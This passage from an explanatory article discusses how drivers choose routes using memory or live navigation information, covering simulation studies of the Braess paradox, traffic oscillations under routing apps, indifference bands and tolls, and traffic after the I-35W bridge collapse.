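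He then noticed that the number of cars on the motorway rose before the travel time did, by about the length of a trip, so the count gives an earlier warning. He tested an imaginary control system that sent cars onto the bypass to keep the count at a target. With a target of 25 cars, traffic mostly flowed freely, and the motorway took 111 seconds on average and the bypass 119. This was close to the system optimum, but drivers on the bypass could have saved time by staying on the motorway. With a target of 30, the averages were 120 and 119 seconds, almost exactly what the user optimum requires. Yet the motorway kept changing irregularly between free flow and a jam, so anyone who looked only at the averages would have wrongly concluded that drivers had reached the user optimum.

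Davis attributes this to an abrupt change in the traffic. Without a bypass, the motorway flowed freely past the broken-down car at 455 cars per hour per lane but jammed at 460. To match the bypass, the motorway's travel time would have to fall between its free-flow and jammed values, and no steady traffic produces that time. Wardrop's principle relies on travel time rising smoothly with traffic. If travel time jumps instead, there may be no equilibrium for drivers to reach.

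His third method gave drivers a forecast based on the count:

1. When a car sets off, the system records how many cars are on the motorway.
2. When the car arrives, the system notes whether its trip took longer than the bypass would have.
3. The system keeps two averages of the recorded counts, one for trips that were slower than the bypass and one for trips that were not.
4. A new driver takes the bypass if the current count is above the midpoint between these averages.

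This approach combines live information with a memory of how earlier counts turned out. With the broken-down car in place, traffic became steady, but the motorway averaged 109 seconds against 120 on the bypass, so drivers had not reached the user optimum. Davis then removed the broken-down car and instead made motorway traffic slow down at the destination, 8 kilometres away, so that travel time rose smoothly with the number of cars. When cars had to slow to 10 metres per second, it took less than an hour for the motorway time to become practically identical to the bypass's 320 seconds. Here the simulated drivers reached the user optimum and stayed there. Their task was easy, though, because only one of the two routes could become congested and everyone who could turn off followed the advice.

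In other simulations, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2009, *Prediction feedback in intelligent traffic systems*) also found that a roadside board showing predicted conditions distributed cars over two routes better than boards showing other information, such as the number of vehicles.

But a forecast has to account for how drivers will react to it. If a display on our two roads predicts 30 minutes for both, the prediction comes true only if 12 drivers take one road and 6 take the other. If it recommends the main road to all 18, the main road takes 42 minutes and the recommendation was wrong. Giving every driver the same advice is therefore wrong unless one road is best even with all the traffic on it. Kaysi's MIT doctoral dissertation, *Framework and Models for the Provision of Real-Time Driver Information* (1992), requires the system to predict how drivers will respond to its guidance and then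 check that the guidance would still be best for them.

Kaysi compared several kinds of guidance in a simulation. Overreaction made guidance harmful when a large share of drivers received it. The harm disappeared when he used this check, included drivers' responses in the forecasts, and updated the guidance so often that only a few drivers received the same advice. Even then, average delay fell only modestly, and it fell most when fewer than half of the drivers had guidance. The longest delays fell more than the average, whatever that share was. Forecasts were also less useful when travel demand varied a lot from day to day or the system was slow to detect accidents, which is when drivers need help most.

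### Drivers who re-route at every junction

The discussion so far has assumed that each driver chooses a route once. Navigation apps recalculate during the trip, which might solve the problem of old information. *Dynamic Flows with Adaptive Route Choice* (Graf, Harks and Sering, 2020) analyses what happens if every driver recalculates perfectly.

In the model of Graf and colleagues, each road has a fixed driving time and a limit on how many cars can pass per minute. Cars beyond that limit wait in a queue. At every junction, a driver adds up the driving times and current waiting times on each route to the destination and takes the first road of the fastest one. Traffic is in what they call an instantaneous dynamic equilibrium if cars enter a road only when it lies on a route that is currently fastest. In the user optimum for traffic that changes over time, each driver instead takes the route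 that will turn out to be fastest, given how the queues develop while he drives.

Their example, with the numbers of cars and minutes scaled up here, shows how far apart the two can be. Drivers want to get from A to D, either by a direct road or through B and C. Both routes take 30 minutes, and the second ends with a 10-minute road from C to D. Another 10-minute road leads from C back to A. The direct road and the road from C to D each let 100 cars through every 10 minutes.

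1. In the first 10 minutes, 300 drivers leave A. Both routes look equally fast, and 100 drivers take the direct road while 200 set off through B and C. No queue forms at A.
2. In the next 10 minutes, 400 other drivers start from C towards D. By minute 20 there are 300 cars in the queue, which means a wait of 30 minutes.
3. The first of the 200 drivers from A now reach C. The road ahead takes 40 minutes, including the queue. Going back to A and taking the direct road would also take 40. Half of the 200 join the queue and half turn back.
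4. From minute 30, the drivers who turned back pass through A, where they started.

All 200 needed 60 minutes for a trip that had looked like 30, although at every junction each of them was on a route that was shortest at that moment according to the live information. Drivers who could foresee the queue at C would all have taken the direct road from A. A queue would have formed on that road, and the last driver would have needed 50 minutes, the same as through C. The 300 drivers would have needed 40 minutes on average instead of 50, and the 400 who started at C would have been no worse off.

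Graf and colleagues studied equilibria in which drivers constantly re-route using live information. They proved that if all drivers have the same destination and cars eventually stop entering the network, everyone arrives in finite time, although some may drive in circles first. This guarantee doesn't hold with more than one destination. They constructed a network in which drivers circle forever under every such equilibrium. The network is complicated and they built it for the proof, so it doesn't predict what will happen in a city, but it shows that constant re-routing doesn't always get people where they want to go.

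The gap between the two equilibria depends on how much the queues change during a trip. If they don't change, the route that is fastest now also turns out to be the fastest, and drivers who re-route on current conditions are at the user optimum.

### Why some models of app routing settle and others do not

This leaves open whether queues ever stop changing when drivers use an app. Two mathematical models seem to give opposite answers.

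*Routing Apps May Deteriorate Performance in Traffic Networks* (Bianchin and Pasqualetti, 2020) models drivers who all follow an app that responds to current travel times at every junction. The share of drivers who take a road grows while that road is faster than the average alternative and shrinks while it is slower. These shares adjust gradually, at about the same speed as traffic itself. The steady states that survive small disturbances are exactly the user optima. The theory guarantees only that a small disturbance stays small, so it may never fade.

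On two parallel roads the reason is visible in the equations. Let z be the number of cars on road 2 minus the number on road 1, r the share of arriving drivers who take road 1, and λ the number of cars that arrive per minute. If both roads are so full that cars leave them at the maximum rate, then

- z changes at the rate (1 − 2r)λ, because only the arriving cars can alter the difference;
- r changes at the rate r(1 − r)z, because drivers move towards the emptier road.

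When the two roads become equally full, r is still well above one half, because it grew the whole time that road 1 was emptier. The arriving cars therefore overfill road 1, and the same then happens in reverse. The quantity z²/2 − λ ln(r(1 − r)) stays constant, so the swings keep their size, like those of a pendulum without friction. If 90 per cent of drivers are heading for road 1 when the roads are equally full, 90 per cent will be heading for road 2 the next time they are equally full.

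In free flow, more cars leave a road when more cars are on it. This damps the swings, and the same model settles at the user optimum. The otherwise endless swings also die out if cars arrive more slowly than the two roads together can discharge them, because the total number of cars on the roads then falls until at least one road flows freely again.

Bianchin and Pasqualetti also simulated a network with the travel times of the Braess example, in which roads have no capacity limit, and traffic still circled around the user optimum. In this network, drivers choose a route at the first junction but reach the last narrow road only later. *The Effect of Modern Traffic Information on Braess' Paradox* (2020) reports a similar pattern from simulated cars on a Braess network, where live predictions led to a stable user optimum in light traffic and to swings in heavier traffic.

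To stop the swings, Bianchin and Pasqualetti proposed that the app shift drivers only when travel times are above their values at the user optimum. They proved that traffic then settles if roads also clear faster as they fill. The app would have to know the travel times at the user optimum in advance, which would be difficult. They also compared their model with sensor data from two parallel freeways in Southern California on one Friday in March 2020 and judged the match good, but one day of counts can't show that apps caused the swings.

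In *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks*, Toso, Frasca and Kibangou (2023) proved that traffic in their model of two parallel routes settles into a single steady state from any starting point. A fraction of the drivers use an app and lean towards the route that is faster now, while the others divide between the routes in fixed proportions.

It is tempting to think that the drivers without an app calm things down. They are not the reason, because the proof holds even if every driver uses the app. The models differ in how drivers respond:

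| Model | Drivers respond to | Response | Do two parallel roads settle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krall and colleagues | past travel times | immediate | only if the delay is short or traffic is light |
| Bianchin and Pasqualetti | current travel times | gradual | in free flow, but not while both roads are full |
| Toso and colleagues | current travel times | immediate | always |

In Toso and colleagues' model, the split of arriving drivers depends only on current travel times. Once the two roads are equally attractive, the split returns to normal, and no lingering response pushes traffic past the balance. Cars can also always leave at the far end, so jams on the two routes dissolve. On parallel roads, either property is enough to stop the swings in the equations for z and r. The full roads in Bianchin and Pasqualetti's model have neither. In Krall and colleagues' model, drivers respond immediately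 but to old information, and a long enough delay brings the swings back. Real apps always have some delay, and drivers can't change roads until the next exit, so the proof of convergence describes the most favourable case.

Traffic can also settle without reaching the user optimum. Toso and colleagues showed that the steady state comes close to equal travel times only if enough drivers use an app and they follow its recommendations closely. In their numerical example, 1,500 cars an hour choose between a short one-lane route and a longer two-lane route, and a third of the drivers without an app take the short one. The two travel times become equal once about 30 per cent of drivers use the app, and additional users have no further effect.

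With 2,100 cars an hour, the outcome is worse. The two routes together could carry 2,700, but the short one admits only 900. In the formulas of Toso and colleagues, about 1,285 cars an hour head for the short route if more than about 42 per cent of drivers use the app and follow it closely. Both routes then take about 7 minutes and look balanced, but 385 cars an hour cannot enter the short one. The queue on the access road grows without end because the app's travel times leave out the wait to enter the routes. In a more detailed simulation of individual cars over 15 minutes, the access road also became more crowded as app use rose, but the crowding levelled off.

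## Does memory or live information work better in a simulated Braess network?

The models so far covered memory and live information separately, on different roads and with different traffic. In 2020 the physicists Stefan Bittihn and Andreas Schadschneider tested both in the same simulated Braess network. The Braess paradox makes trips longer only if drivers reach the user optimum, so the two physicists asked whether drivers choosing their own routes would reach it. In the network with the new road, drivers who relied on memory came close to a user optimum in all four cases tested. Drivers with live information settled there in only one case, and in the other three traffic kept swinging between routes.

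### Cars that hop from cell to cell

Each road in the simulation is a row of cells, each empty or holding one car. The computer picks a cell at random. If it holds a car and the next cell is empty, the car moves forward one cell. If the next cell is full, the car stays, so cars cannot overtake. One time step consists of as many picks as the network has cells, so each car gets one chance to move per step on average. Researchers introduced this model, the totally asymmetric exclusion process, to describe how living cells build proteins.

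Bittihn and Schadschneider (2016), in *Braess Paradox in a network of totally asymmetric exclusion processes*, explain how travel time depends on the density ρ, the share of a road's cells that hold a car. On a ring road with evenly spread cars, the next cell is empty with probability 1 − ρ, so a car needs 1/(1 − ρ) steps on average to move one cell and L/(1 − ρ) steps to cover a road of L cells. A road of 100 cells takes 100 steps when it is empty, 200 with 50 cars and 1,000 with 90. Travel times rise slowly at first and then very steeply, whereas in Braess's own example they rise in a straight line.

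The number of cars that pass any point on such a road is ρ(1 − ρ) per step. It is highest when the road is half full, at one car every four steps. On a fuller road, fewer cars get through because they block each other.

The network has the same layout as Braess's, with two short roads of 100 cells and two long roads of 500. The short roads correspond to Braess's narrow ones, because a given number of cars fills them sooner. Drivers can take three routes:

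- the short-first route, a short road followed by a long one;
- the long-first route, a long road followed by a short one;
- the new route, which uses both short roads and the new road between them.

A car that reaches the destination returns to the start through one extra cell and sets off again. The number of cars therefore stays constant, and every driver repeats the same trip, like a commuter.

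### Finding the user optima by fixing every choice

Before letting drivers choose their routes, Bittihn and Schadschneider (2018), in *Braess paradox in a network with stochastic dynamics and fixed strategies*, gave every car a permanent route. They simulated many different splits of cars between the routes to find which were pure user optima, and compared the travel times there with those of the user optimum without the new road.

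The new road shortened trips only when traffic was very light. Once cars filled more than about a tenth of the cells, the paradox occurred in almost every case where a user optimum was found. In heavy traffic, many ways of dividing the cars among the routes ended in gridlock. All routes share the first and last cells, so one completely full route stops every car in the network, and if drivers keep to fixed routes, the jam never clears.

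In the 2016 study, cars had no fixed routes and turned at random at the junctions, all with the same probabilities, so any user optimum was a mixed one. The paradox appeared at densities between about 0.1 and 0.3. At intermediate densities above that range, there was often no user optimum, because random turning made the jams grow and shrink. A car's travel time depended on where the jam began when the car reached it, and average travel times became stable only over very long periods.

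Travel times in a random simulation are never exactly equal, so the physicists accepted a split as a user optimum if the differences in travel time between each pair of routes added up to less than 100 steps. With three routes, this sum is twice the difference between the fastest and the slowest, so those two had to be less than 50 steps apart.

### How the simulated drivers choose

In the 2020 studies, each driver has an estimated travel time for every route and follows these rules:

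1. On one trip in ten, the driver picks a route at random. The pick can also be the fastest route.
2. On the other trips, the driver adds up the differences between the estimates for each pair of routes. If the sum is below 10 steps, he keeps the route of his last trip. Otherwise he takes the route with the lowest estimate.
3. If the next cell at a junction is full, the driver may change his mind. If he is on a slower route because of a random pick, he changes at once. If he is on the route he believes fastest, he first waits for a tenth of the time he expects to save. Someone who expects to save 100 steps waits 10.

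The second rule is meant to give drivers an indifference band, but this can fail with three routes. If one route is much slower than the other two, the sum is always above 10, and drivers switch between the two faster routes to save even a single step.

Drivers who use memory average their travel times on each route over their last 30 trips, which Bittihn and Schadschneider take to be about a month of commuting. They also remember their latest trip on each route, however long ago it was. At the start of a run, drivers try every route and then keep driving until their memories are full.

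When a driver takes the same route every time, the newest trip counts for 1/30 of the average, or about 0.033. This is close to the learning rate of 0.024 that Wu and colleagues estimated for commuters in Ann Arbor. But once he has rejected a route, random picks bring him back to it on only about one trip in 30, so his opinion of it usually rests on one or two trips, and one unlucky trip can put him off for a long time.

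Drivers who use live information get a travel time estimate for each route based on the current position of every car. The computer counts the cars on each road to find the density ρ, estimates the road's travel time as L/(1 − ρ), and adds up the times along each route. This imitates a navigation app that tracks the positions of all its users. The estimate ignores waiting at junctions and treats the cars on a road as evenly spread.

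### Four test cases

Bittihn and Schadschneider chose four combinations of traffic and road length. The times in the table are in steps and come from the earlier searches with fixed routes or fixed turning probabilities.

| Case | Cars | Length of new road | User optimum without new road | User optimum with new road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 156 | 97 | 692 | 615, with everyone on the new route |
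| 2 | 154 | 339 | 691 | 670 (pure) or 667 (mixed), with all routes in use |
| 3 | 248 | 37 | 764 | 978 (pure) or 895 (mixed) |
| 4 | 712 | 218 | 1,991 | 2,177 (pure only) |

At the user optimum, the new road helps drivers in cases 1 and 2 and harms them in cases 3 and 4. In the two harmful cases, even a traffic controller who assigned every car a route could not use the new road to shorten the longest trip.

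Case 3 shows that the extra time comes from all the cars sharing one short road. It has two pure user optima. In one, half the drivers take the short-first route and half take the new route, so all 248 cars start on the same short road. In its mirror image, they all finish on the other short road. A road lets through about one car every four steps, so 248 cars need about 992 steps to get through it once. The measured time was 978 steps, because a road of only 100 cells lets cars through slightly faster. Without the new road, the cars divide between the two short roads and a trip takes 764 steps.

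Without the new road, both kinds of drivers reached the user optimum in all four cases, with half the cars on each route. In case 4, the most crowded, travel times on the two routes were equal with live information but slightly longer than expected. With memory, they became equal only after a long time.

This result is weak evidence for live information. The two old routes are mirror images, so an even split is always best, and a driver who counts cars and takes the emptier route helps to produce it. Errors in the formula matter little because they are the same for both routes, so the comparison between them is still correct. Bittihn and Schadschneider call the result unsurprising. Real alternatives, such as a motorway and a road through downtown, are rarely mirror images.

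In Case 1, almost all drivers took the new route once the new road was added, as the user optimum requires, whether they used memory or live information. The 156 cars then go round a single loop of about 300 cells. The formula gives about 625 steps for this loop, close to the 615 that the physicists measured. A driver who switched to an old route would need roughly 700 steps, so live information can safely give everyone the same advice here.

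In Case 2, the pure user optimum puts 36 cars on the short-first route, 30 on the long-first route and 88 on the new one. The drivers with memory came very close to this split. All three routes took about the expected time, and trips were shorter than without the new road.

With live information, the number of cars on each route swung around the user-optimum values, but trips on all three routes took longer than expected, and also longer than without the new road. At the user optimum, the new road would have saved only 21 steps, or 3 per cent, so the swings did not have to add much delay to make the road harmful.

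In the earlier example of the main road and the side road, swings in traffic left the average time on each road unchanged, because travel time rose in a straight line with the number of cars. Here travel time rises more steeply as a road fills, so busy periods add more time than quiet periods save. By the formula, a 100-cell road that always has 50 cars takes 200 steps. If it alternates between 30 and 70 cars, it takes 143 and 333 steps, an average of 238. The loss therefore shows up even in the average time on each road.

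In Case 3, drivers with memory and drivers with live information both ended up near the same pure user optimum, with about half of them on the short-first route, half on the new route and almost nobody on the long-first route. With memory, traffic settled and the two used routes took equal time, while with live information the split swung strongly and the average times of the two routes were close but not equal. Both kinds of drivers had longer trips than without the new road, which is the Braess paradox.

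The results don't explain why both ended up at this optimum and not at its mirror image. The re-routing rule may favour it, because a driver who finds the entrance to the new road blocked can still turn onto the long road ahead, which moves cars from the new route to the short-first route. Bittihn and Schadschneider did not test this.

**Case 4.** Cars filled half of all the cells. The drivers with memory took a long time to get started because they all tried out every route and blocked one another. Unlike the gridlocks with permanent routes, these jams cleared, because drivers could change routes at the junctions. The average times of all three routes then came close to the expected 2,177 steps, although the split of drivers between routes kept fluctuating somewhat.

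With live information, the swings were stronger and centred on a split slightly different from the user optimum. The long-first route and the new route took longer than the old routes had without the new road, and the short-first route took less time. The physicists count this as reaching the user optimum on average, but the three routes' travel times were unequal, so drivers reached it only approximately.

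### Why live information made traffic swing

Bittihn and Schadschneider attribute the swings to higher density, but their own cases don't quite fit this. With the new road, traffic settled in case 1, where cars filled 12 per cent of the cells, but swung in case 2, where they filled 10 per cent. The number of routes drivers need to use fits the results better. In case 1 everyone should take the same route, whereas in the other cases drivers have to divide between routes even though they all see the same ranking of routes.

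The estimates were also much less accurate in the cases with swings. In case 1 they were always within 15 per cent of the actual travel time. In case 2, with the new road, they were wrong by up to almost 30 per cent, and in case 3 the estimate for the new route was sometimes wrong by more than 100 per cent. When that estimate was too high, the estimate for the short-first route was too low, and vice versa.

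One reason is that the formula uses only the number of cars, not where they are on the road. With 50 cars on a 100-cell road, the estimate is 200 steps. But if those cars are queued behind a busy junction that lets one through every eight steps, a car joining the queue needs at least 400 steps.

The physicists suspect that these errors caused the swings. But the swings may have caused the errors, since an estimate based on where cars are now becomes wrong when the next drivers all take another route. A simulation with a better formula could separate the two explanations. If the swings persisted, the cause would be overreaction rather than a crude estimate.

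Information about finished trips worked much worse. In his doctoral thesis, *Stochastic Transport Models on Simple Networks*, Bittihn (2018) used the roads and traffic of case 3 and gave all drivers the time of the most recent finished trip on each route. The number of cars on each route swung widely with and without the new road. Even without the new road, when the two routes took equal time on average, trips took much longer than at the user optimum. Counting cars avoids part of this problem because, as Davis found, the count rises before the travel time.

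Memory probably helped because drivers did not all have the same information. Each relied on his own 30 trips, so two drivers at the start could rank the routes differently, and a single bad trip hardly changed anyone's opinion of his usual route. The simulation also made things easier because drivers set off one after another, whenever they finished the last trip. As the potential argument showed, drivers who switch in turn find the user optimum more easily than drivers who all switch together. Real commuters all choose within an hour or two each morning, before they know what the others have done.

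### Some drivers with memory, others with an app

Some drivers on real roads rely on memory and others on live information, so the two physicists mixed both kinds in *The Effect of Modern Traffic Information on Braess' Paradox*, using the 248-car network of case 3. They gave live information to 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of the drivers, and the rest used memory.

Without the new road, the mix of memory and live information made little difference. Both routes took close to the expected 764 steps, and most drivers kept to one route. Bittihn's thesis reports that live information made the split between routes slightly steadier in this case.

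With the new road, *The Effect of Modern Traffic Information on Braess’ Paradox* reports three results:

- In all five mixes, about half the drivers took the short-first route, half the new route and almost nobody the long-first route.
- The two used routes took between 895 and 978 steps on average, the times of the mixed and the pure user optimum. Trips were therefore always longer than without the new road.
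- The more drivers had live information, the more of them switched routes from one trip to the next. When everyone used memory, the great majority stayed on their route. When everyone had live information, about as many switched as stayed.

The average times are below 978 steps, probably because random choices put about one trip in 30 on the long-first route, which leaves fewer cars on the crowded first short road. A rough calculation that allows for this gives about 945 steps.

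A driver who picks one of three routes at random once in ten trips, and otherwise always returns to his favourite, would switch on up to about one trip in eight. The drivers with memory can therefore be near a pure user optimum even if some of them still switch routes. Switching on every second trip is far more than random picks can explain.

The split of cars suggests that the drivers with live information had not reached the mixed user optimum, although people switch all the time in that state too. In the mixed user optimum of case 3, about 9 per cent of drivers take the short-first route, 78 per cent the new route and 13 per cent the long-first route, which is far from the split of half, half and nobody seen with live information. Bittihn and Schadschneider add that only each driver's choice probabilities could settle the matter.

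Route switching grew steadily with the share of live information, but the gap between the average times of the two used routes did not, so looking only at average times would have missed most of the instability.

### How far the ranking holds

The plots comparing the four cases each show a single run, but the physicists saw the same behaviour when they repeated the runs with other random numbers, so chance is unlikely to explain the results. The choice of settings is a bigger concern. All results use a memory of 30 trips, a threshold of 10 steps, random route choices on one trip in ten, and the same waiting rule at junctions. Bittihn's thesis leaves other values to future work. The theory of day-to-day learning suggests that they could change the outcome, since a shorter memory gives the newest trip more weight and makes traffic less stable.

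The reference points are also approximate. Bittihn and Schadschneider accepted the mixed user optimum of case 3 even though the differences between its routes added up to 78 steps. Drivers who respond to a total difference of 10 steps have no reason to stay in that state, so unsurprisingly none of the simulations ended there.

The studies also did not measure regret. They found that average times on the used routes were nearly equal and that, with memory, the split was fairly steady. These results are relevant to the average test and the settling test, but not to the fastest-route test. The drivers with memory also changed routes when they saw a full cell ahead, so they were not relying on memory alone.

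Live information also did not protect drivers from the Braess paradox in a more detailed model. In *The Braess's Paradox in Dynamic Traffic*, Zhuang, Huang and colleagues (2022) simulated cars on a small street grid with stop signs. Every car estimated the travel time of each route from the current positions and speeds of the other cars, and took the fastest. In heavy traffic, an added street made the average trip 10 per cent longer on a grid with 400-metre blocks and 16 per cent longer with 50-metre blocks. In light traffic, it shortened trips. Zhuang and colleagues did not calculate the user optimum of their grid or test drivers with memory, so their study supports only half of the result.

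The other half, that memory works better than live information, did not hold up in a later model. *Exploring the Braess Paradox* (Lassarre, Schadschneider and Tordeux, 2025) also simulates a fixed number of cars, between 10 and 440, going round a Braess network. The town roads release cars one at a time, so the time to drive them rises in proportion to the number of cars. The highways take the same time on average however many cars use them, and the new road takes no time at all. At the user optimum, the new road makes trips longer when there are between 100 and 400 cars, and above 400 nobody uses it.

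Drivers who took the route with the lowest average travel time over their last ten trips on it ended up far from the user optimum, especially in heavy traffic, and the results varied a lot. Memories of two or five trips gave similar results. Drivers who chose a route at the start using live information also missed the user optimum. They suffered less from the new road in medium traffic, but in heavy traffic they kept using it when they should have left it empty, and their trips were longer than at the user optimum. The drivers who came closest used live information at the start and checked it again at the junction before the new road. Their average travel times almost matched the user optimum, although fewer of them took the new road than at the user optimum.

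Learning from memory was harder in this model. Highway trip times vary randomly, with a standard deviation as large as their mean, so an average over ten trips is typically wrong by about a third. Drivers also never picked a route at random, so they could avoid a route for good after a few unlucky trips. Live information was better than in the 2020 studies, because the formula gives the exact average time for the current number of cars on each road. Which kind of information brings drivers closer to the user optimum may therefore depend mainly on how accurate each is, and neither model based that accuracy on measurements of real drivers or apps.

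## What if drivers ignore small time savings?

The fastest-route test fails if any driver could save even one minute by switching roads, but few commuters would change their way to work for a minute. If drivers ignore small savings, traffic can settle in many states, and the user optimum is only one of them. Which state it settles in depends partly on what happened on the roads earlier.

### A range of resting states

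Mahmassani and Chang (1987), in *On Boundedly Rational User Equilibrium in Transportation Systems*, gave this idea its name. "Bounded rationality" is Herbert Simon's term for how people with limited information or time to think settle for a good enough option. A transport system is in a boundedly rational user equilibrium when every user is satisfied with their current choice. Mahmassani and Chang applied this to commuters who all pass through a single bottleneck, and later researchers applied it to routes. In the textbook by Boyles and colleagues, the condition is that the travel time on every route in use exceeds that of the fastest route by at most a fixed amount, called the indifference band. If the band is zero, the condition describes the user optimum. The user optimum also meets the condition for any larger band.

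Suppose that the 18 drivers on the main road and the side road switch only if this saves them more than 10 minutes.

| On main road | Main road time | Side road time | Most a driver could save by switching alone | Total for all 18 | Can it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 24 | 39 | 13 | 567 | No |
| 10 | 26 | 36 | 8 | 548 | Yes |
| 11 | 28 | 33 | 3 | 539 | Yes |
| 12 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 540 | Yes |
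| 13 | 32 | 27 | 2 | 551 | Yes |
| 14 | 34 | 24 | 7 | 572 | Yes |
| 15 | 36 | 21 | 12 | 603 | No |

If drivers ignore small time savings, any split with 10 to 14 drivers on the main road can last, because nobody would save enough time by switching. Without this band, somebody would have a reason to switch until the split was 12 and 6. All five splits pass the settling test, but only 12 and 6 passes the other two tests. Total travel time ranges from slightly below its value at the user optimum to 6 per cent above it.

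The range of splits that can last is wide when roads slow down little with each added car, because many drivers must switch routes before the difference in travel time exceeds the band. Here each driver who switches changes the difference by 5 minutes. If each switch changed it by 20 minutes, only the split of 12 and 6 and the splits one driver away from it could last.

In larger networks the resting states can differ much more. Lou, Yin and Lawphongpanich (2010), in *Robust Congestion Pricing under Boundedly Rational Travel Behaviors*, took Braess's network with six cars, added a second connecting road in the opposite direction, and set the band to 15 minutes. In one resting state, three cars take each old route and nobody uses the connecting roads. In another, four cars use both narrow roads and two use both long roads. Halfway between these two states, the slowest route in use takes 24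 minutes longer than the fastest, so drivers start to switch. A planner who knows two resting states therefore can't assume that their average is also a resting state.

Ignoring small time savings can also prevent the Braess paradox. In Braess's original example, the first driver to try the new road cuts his trip from 83 minutes to 81. If all six drivers ignored savings of 2 minutes, nobody would switch, and their trips would stay at 83 minutes instead of rising to 92.

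### Why tolls become less predictable

Economists' standard remedy for congestion is a toll that charges each driver for the delay they cause others. If drivers always choose the cheapest route, counting both time and tolls, this toll turns the system optimum into the user optimum. Lou and colleagues showed that the toll can make congestion worse when drivers have an indifference band.

In their smallest example, 2,000 cars choose among three parallel roads. The first takes 2 minutes per thousand cars, the second always takes 5 minutes, and the third takes 2 minutes plus 1 minute per thousand cars. At the system optimum, the first and third roads carry 1,000 cars each and the average trip takes 2.5 minutes. If drivers ignore savings of up to 3 minutes and there is no toll, the worst resting state has everyone on the first road, and each trip takes 4 minutes.

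The standard toll, worth 2 minutes on the first road and 1 minute on the third, makes the worst case worse. All 2,000 cars can now stay on the toll-free road and take 5 minutes each. The first road is empty, but after counting the toll, a driver would save only 3 minutes by switching to it, which is not enough.

Lou and colleagues also compared the standard toll with one designed to make the worst case as good as possible. They used a network with nine junctions and a band of 20 per cent of the trip time at the user optimum. The figures are total travel times in the network's own units.

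| Toll | Best resting state | Worst resting state |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,309 | 2,793 |
| Standard toll | 2,254 | 2,735 |
| Toll designed for the worst case | 2,306 | 2,509 |

The standard toll can achieve the system optimum, but it can also leave traffic about as bad as with no toll. The toll designed for the worst case makes the range of outcomes much narrower but eliminates almost all of the possible gain. Lou and colleagues found these states with a search that isn't guaranteed to find the best or worst, so the true ranges may be wider.

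The size of the band matters a lot. Without tolls, the worst state on this network was 9.2 per cent slower than the best with a band of 10 per cent, and 21 per cent slower with a band of 20 per cent. On the Sioux Falls network, the difference never exceeded 6.7 per cent. The toll designed for a 20 per cent band beat the standard toll in the worst case only if drivers' actual band was at least 8 per cent. But small errors in estimating the band do not change the forecast abruptly, since *The Boundedly Rational User Equilibrium* proves that the best and worst total travel times change continuously with the band.

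Boyles and colleagues add that planners lack efficient methods for finding these equilibria in large networks. A related model that is easier to compute excludes routes that are too slow or contain too large a detour, and specifies the probability that drivers choose each remaining route. Nagae (2026), in *A Link-Based Algorithm for Stochastic User Equilibrium with Bounded Choice*, solved it on a personal computer for networks such as Winnipeg and Barcelona in times ranging from a few minutes to about fifteen.

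### How a temporary delay can change traffic for good

Suppose the 18 drivers are at the user optimum, with 12 on the main road, and roadworks then add 15 minutes to that road. The drivers still have a band of 10 minutes and switch one at a time.

1. The main road now takes 45 minutes and the side road 30. A main-road driver who switches needs 33 minutes and saves 12, so one driver switches.
2. With 11 on the main road, it takes 43 minutes. The next driver to switch would need 36 minutes and save only 7, so nobody else does.
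3. The roadworks end. The main road takes 28 minutes and the side road 33. A driver who went back to the main road would save 3 minutes, so nobody goes back.

The split has moved from 12 and 6 to 11 and 7 and stays there, although the roads are the same as before. Drivers without a band would have moved to 9 and 9 during the roadworks and returned to 12 and 6 afterwards. To get the twelfth driver back, the city would have to temporarily add at least 8 minutes to the side road. The new split happens to be the system optimum, so the roadworks have cut total travel time by a minute. A delay on the side road could just as easily have shifted traffic the other way.

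Guo and Liu (2011) turned this into a model of day-to-day learning in *Bounded Rationality and Irreversible Network Change*. Each day, a route is acceptable if its travel time is within the band of the fastest route's. Traffic then moves part of the way towards the nearest split that uses only acceptable routes. The split stops changing exactly when it is a boundedly rational user equilibrium.

Guo and Liu applied their model to 50 units of traffic on three parallel roads, with drivers ignoring time savings within a band of 10 time units. At first the roads carried 31, 8 and 11 units. Guo and Liu closed a lane on the first road for 20 days and then reopened it. Traffic settled at about 26.9, 11.6 and 11.5, so the temporary closure raised traffic on the second road by almost half. Total travel time rose from 3,016 to 3,025, compared with 3,000 at the user optimum. In this run, traffic moved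 a tenth of the way each day. When it moved in larger steps, the first road sometimes ended up with more traffic than before the closure, so a closure doesn't always reduce a road's traffic permanently.

### The bridge in Minneapolis

The I-35W motorway bridge over the Mississippi in Minneapolis, which had carried about 140,000 vehicle trips a day, collapsed on 1 August 2007. In *The traffic and behavioral effects of the I-35W Mississippi River bridge collapse*, Zhu, Levinson and colleagues report that traffic took several weeks to reach a new equilibrium. A replacement bridge opened in the same place on 18 September 2008.

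Guo and Liu compared weekday traffic on the bridge between 6 and 10 in the morning, from September to December in 2006 and 2008. About 36,000 vehicles crossed each morning before the collapse and about 28,000 after the reopening, a drop of 22 per cent. Both numbers were stable from week to week, so drivers had settled into a different state in each period.

If the number of trips and the roads were the same in both years, at least one of these states was not the user optimum, because the user optimum has only one set of road flows. Guo and Liu ran their model on a map of the region with 22,476 road sections, starting from the user optimum and using an indifference band of 10 per cent of the fastest trip time. After the simulated collapse and reopening, morning traffic on the bridge was 29 per cent lower than before, close to the observed drop. Because they had tried several combinations of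 settings by hand and chosen the one that fitted best, the match shows only that an indifference band can produce such a drop.

Other explanations are possible. Travel demand fell slightly in 2008 because of the economic crisis, though probably not by enough to explain the low traffic on I-35W. The parallel I-94 bridge kept an extra lane until 12 October 2008, which may have drawn some drivers in the first weeks, but traffic on I-35W stayed low long after the lane closed. Some people may also have been afraid of the new bridge. In a summary, the Minnesota Department of Transportation (MnDOT, 2010) concludes that travellers tend to avoid the site of a disaster even after its repair, and cites a similar pattern in the San Francisco Bay Area. Traffic counts can't separate fear from indifference to small savings, since both keep drivers off the bridge.

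### How large is the band?

Di, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Indifference bands for boundedly rational route switching*, used GPS records of 143 Minneapolis-area commuters from two to three weeks before the new bridge opened and eight to ten weeks after. They analysed the 78 people whose commute would be faster over the new bridge, of whom 47 switched to it and 31 did not.

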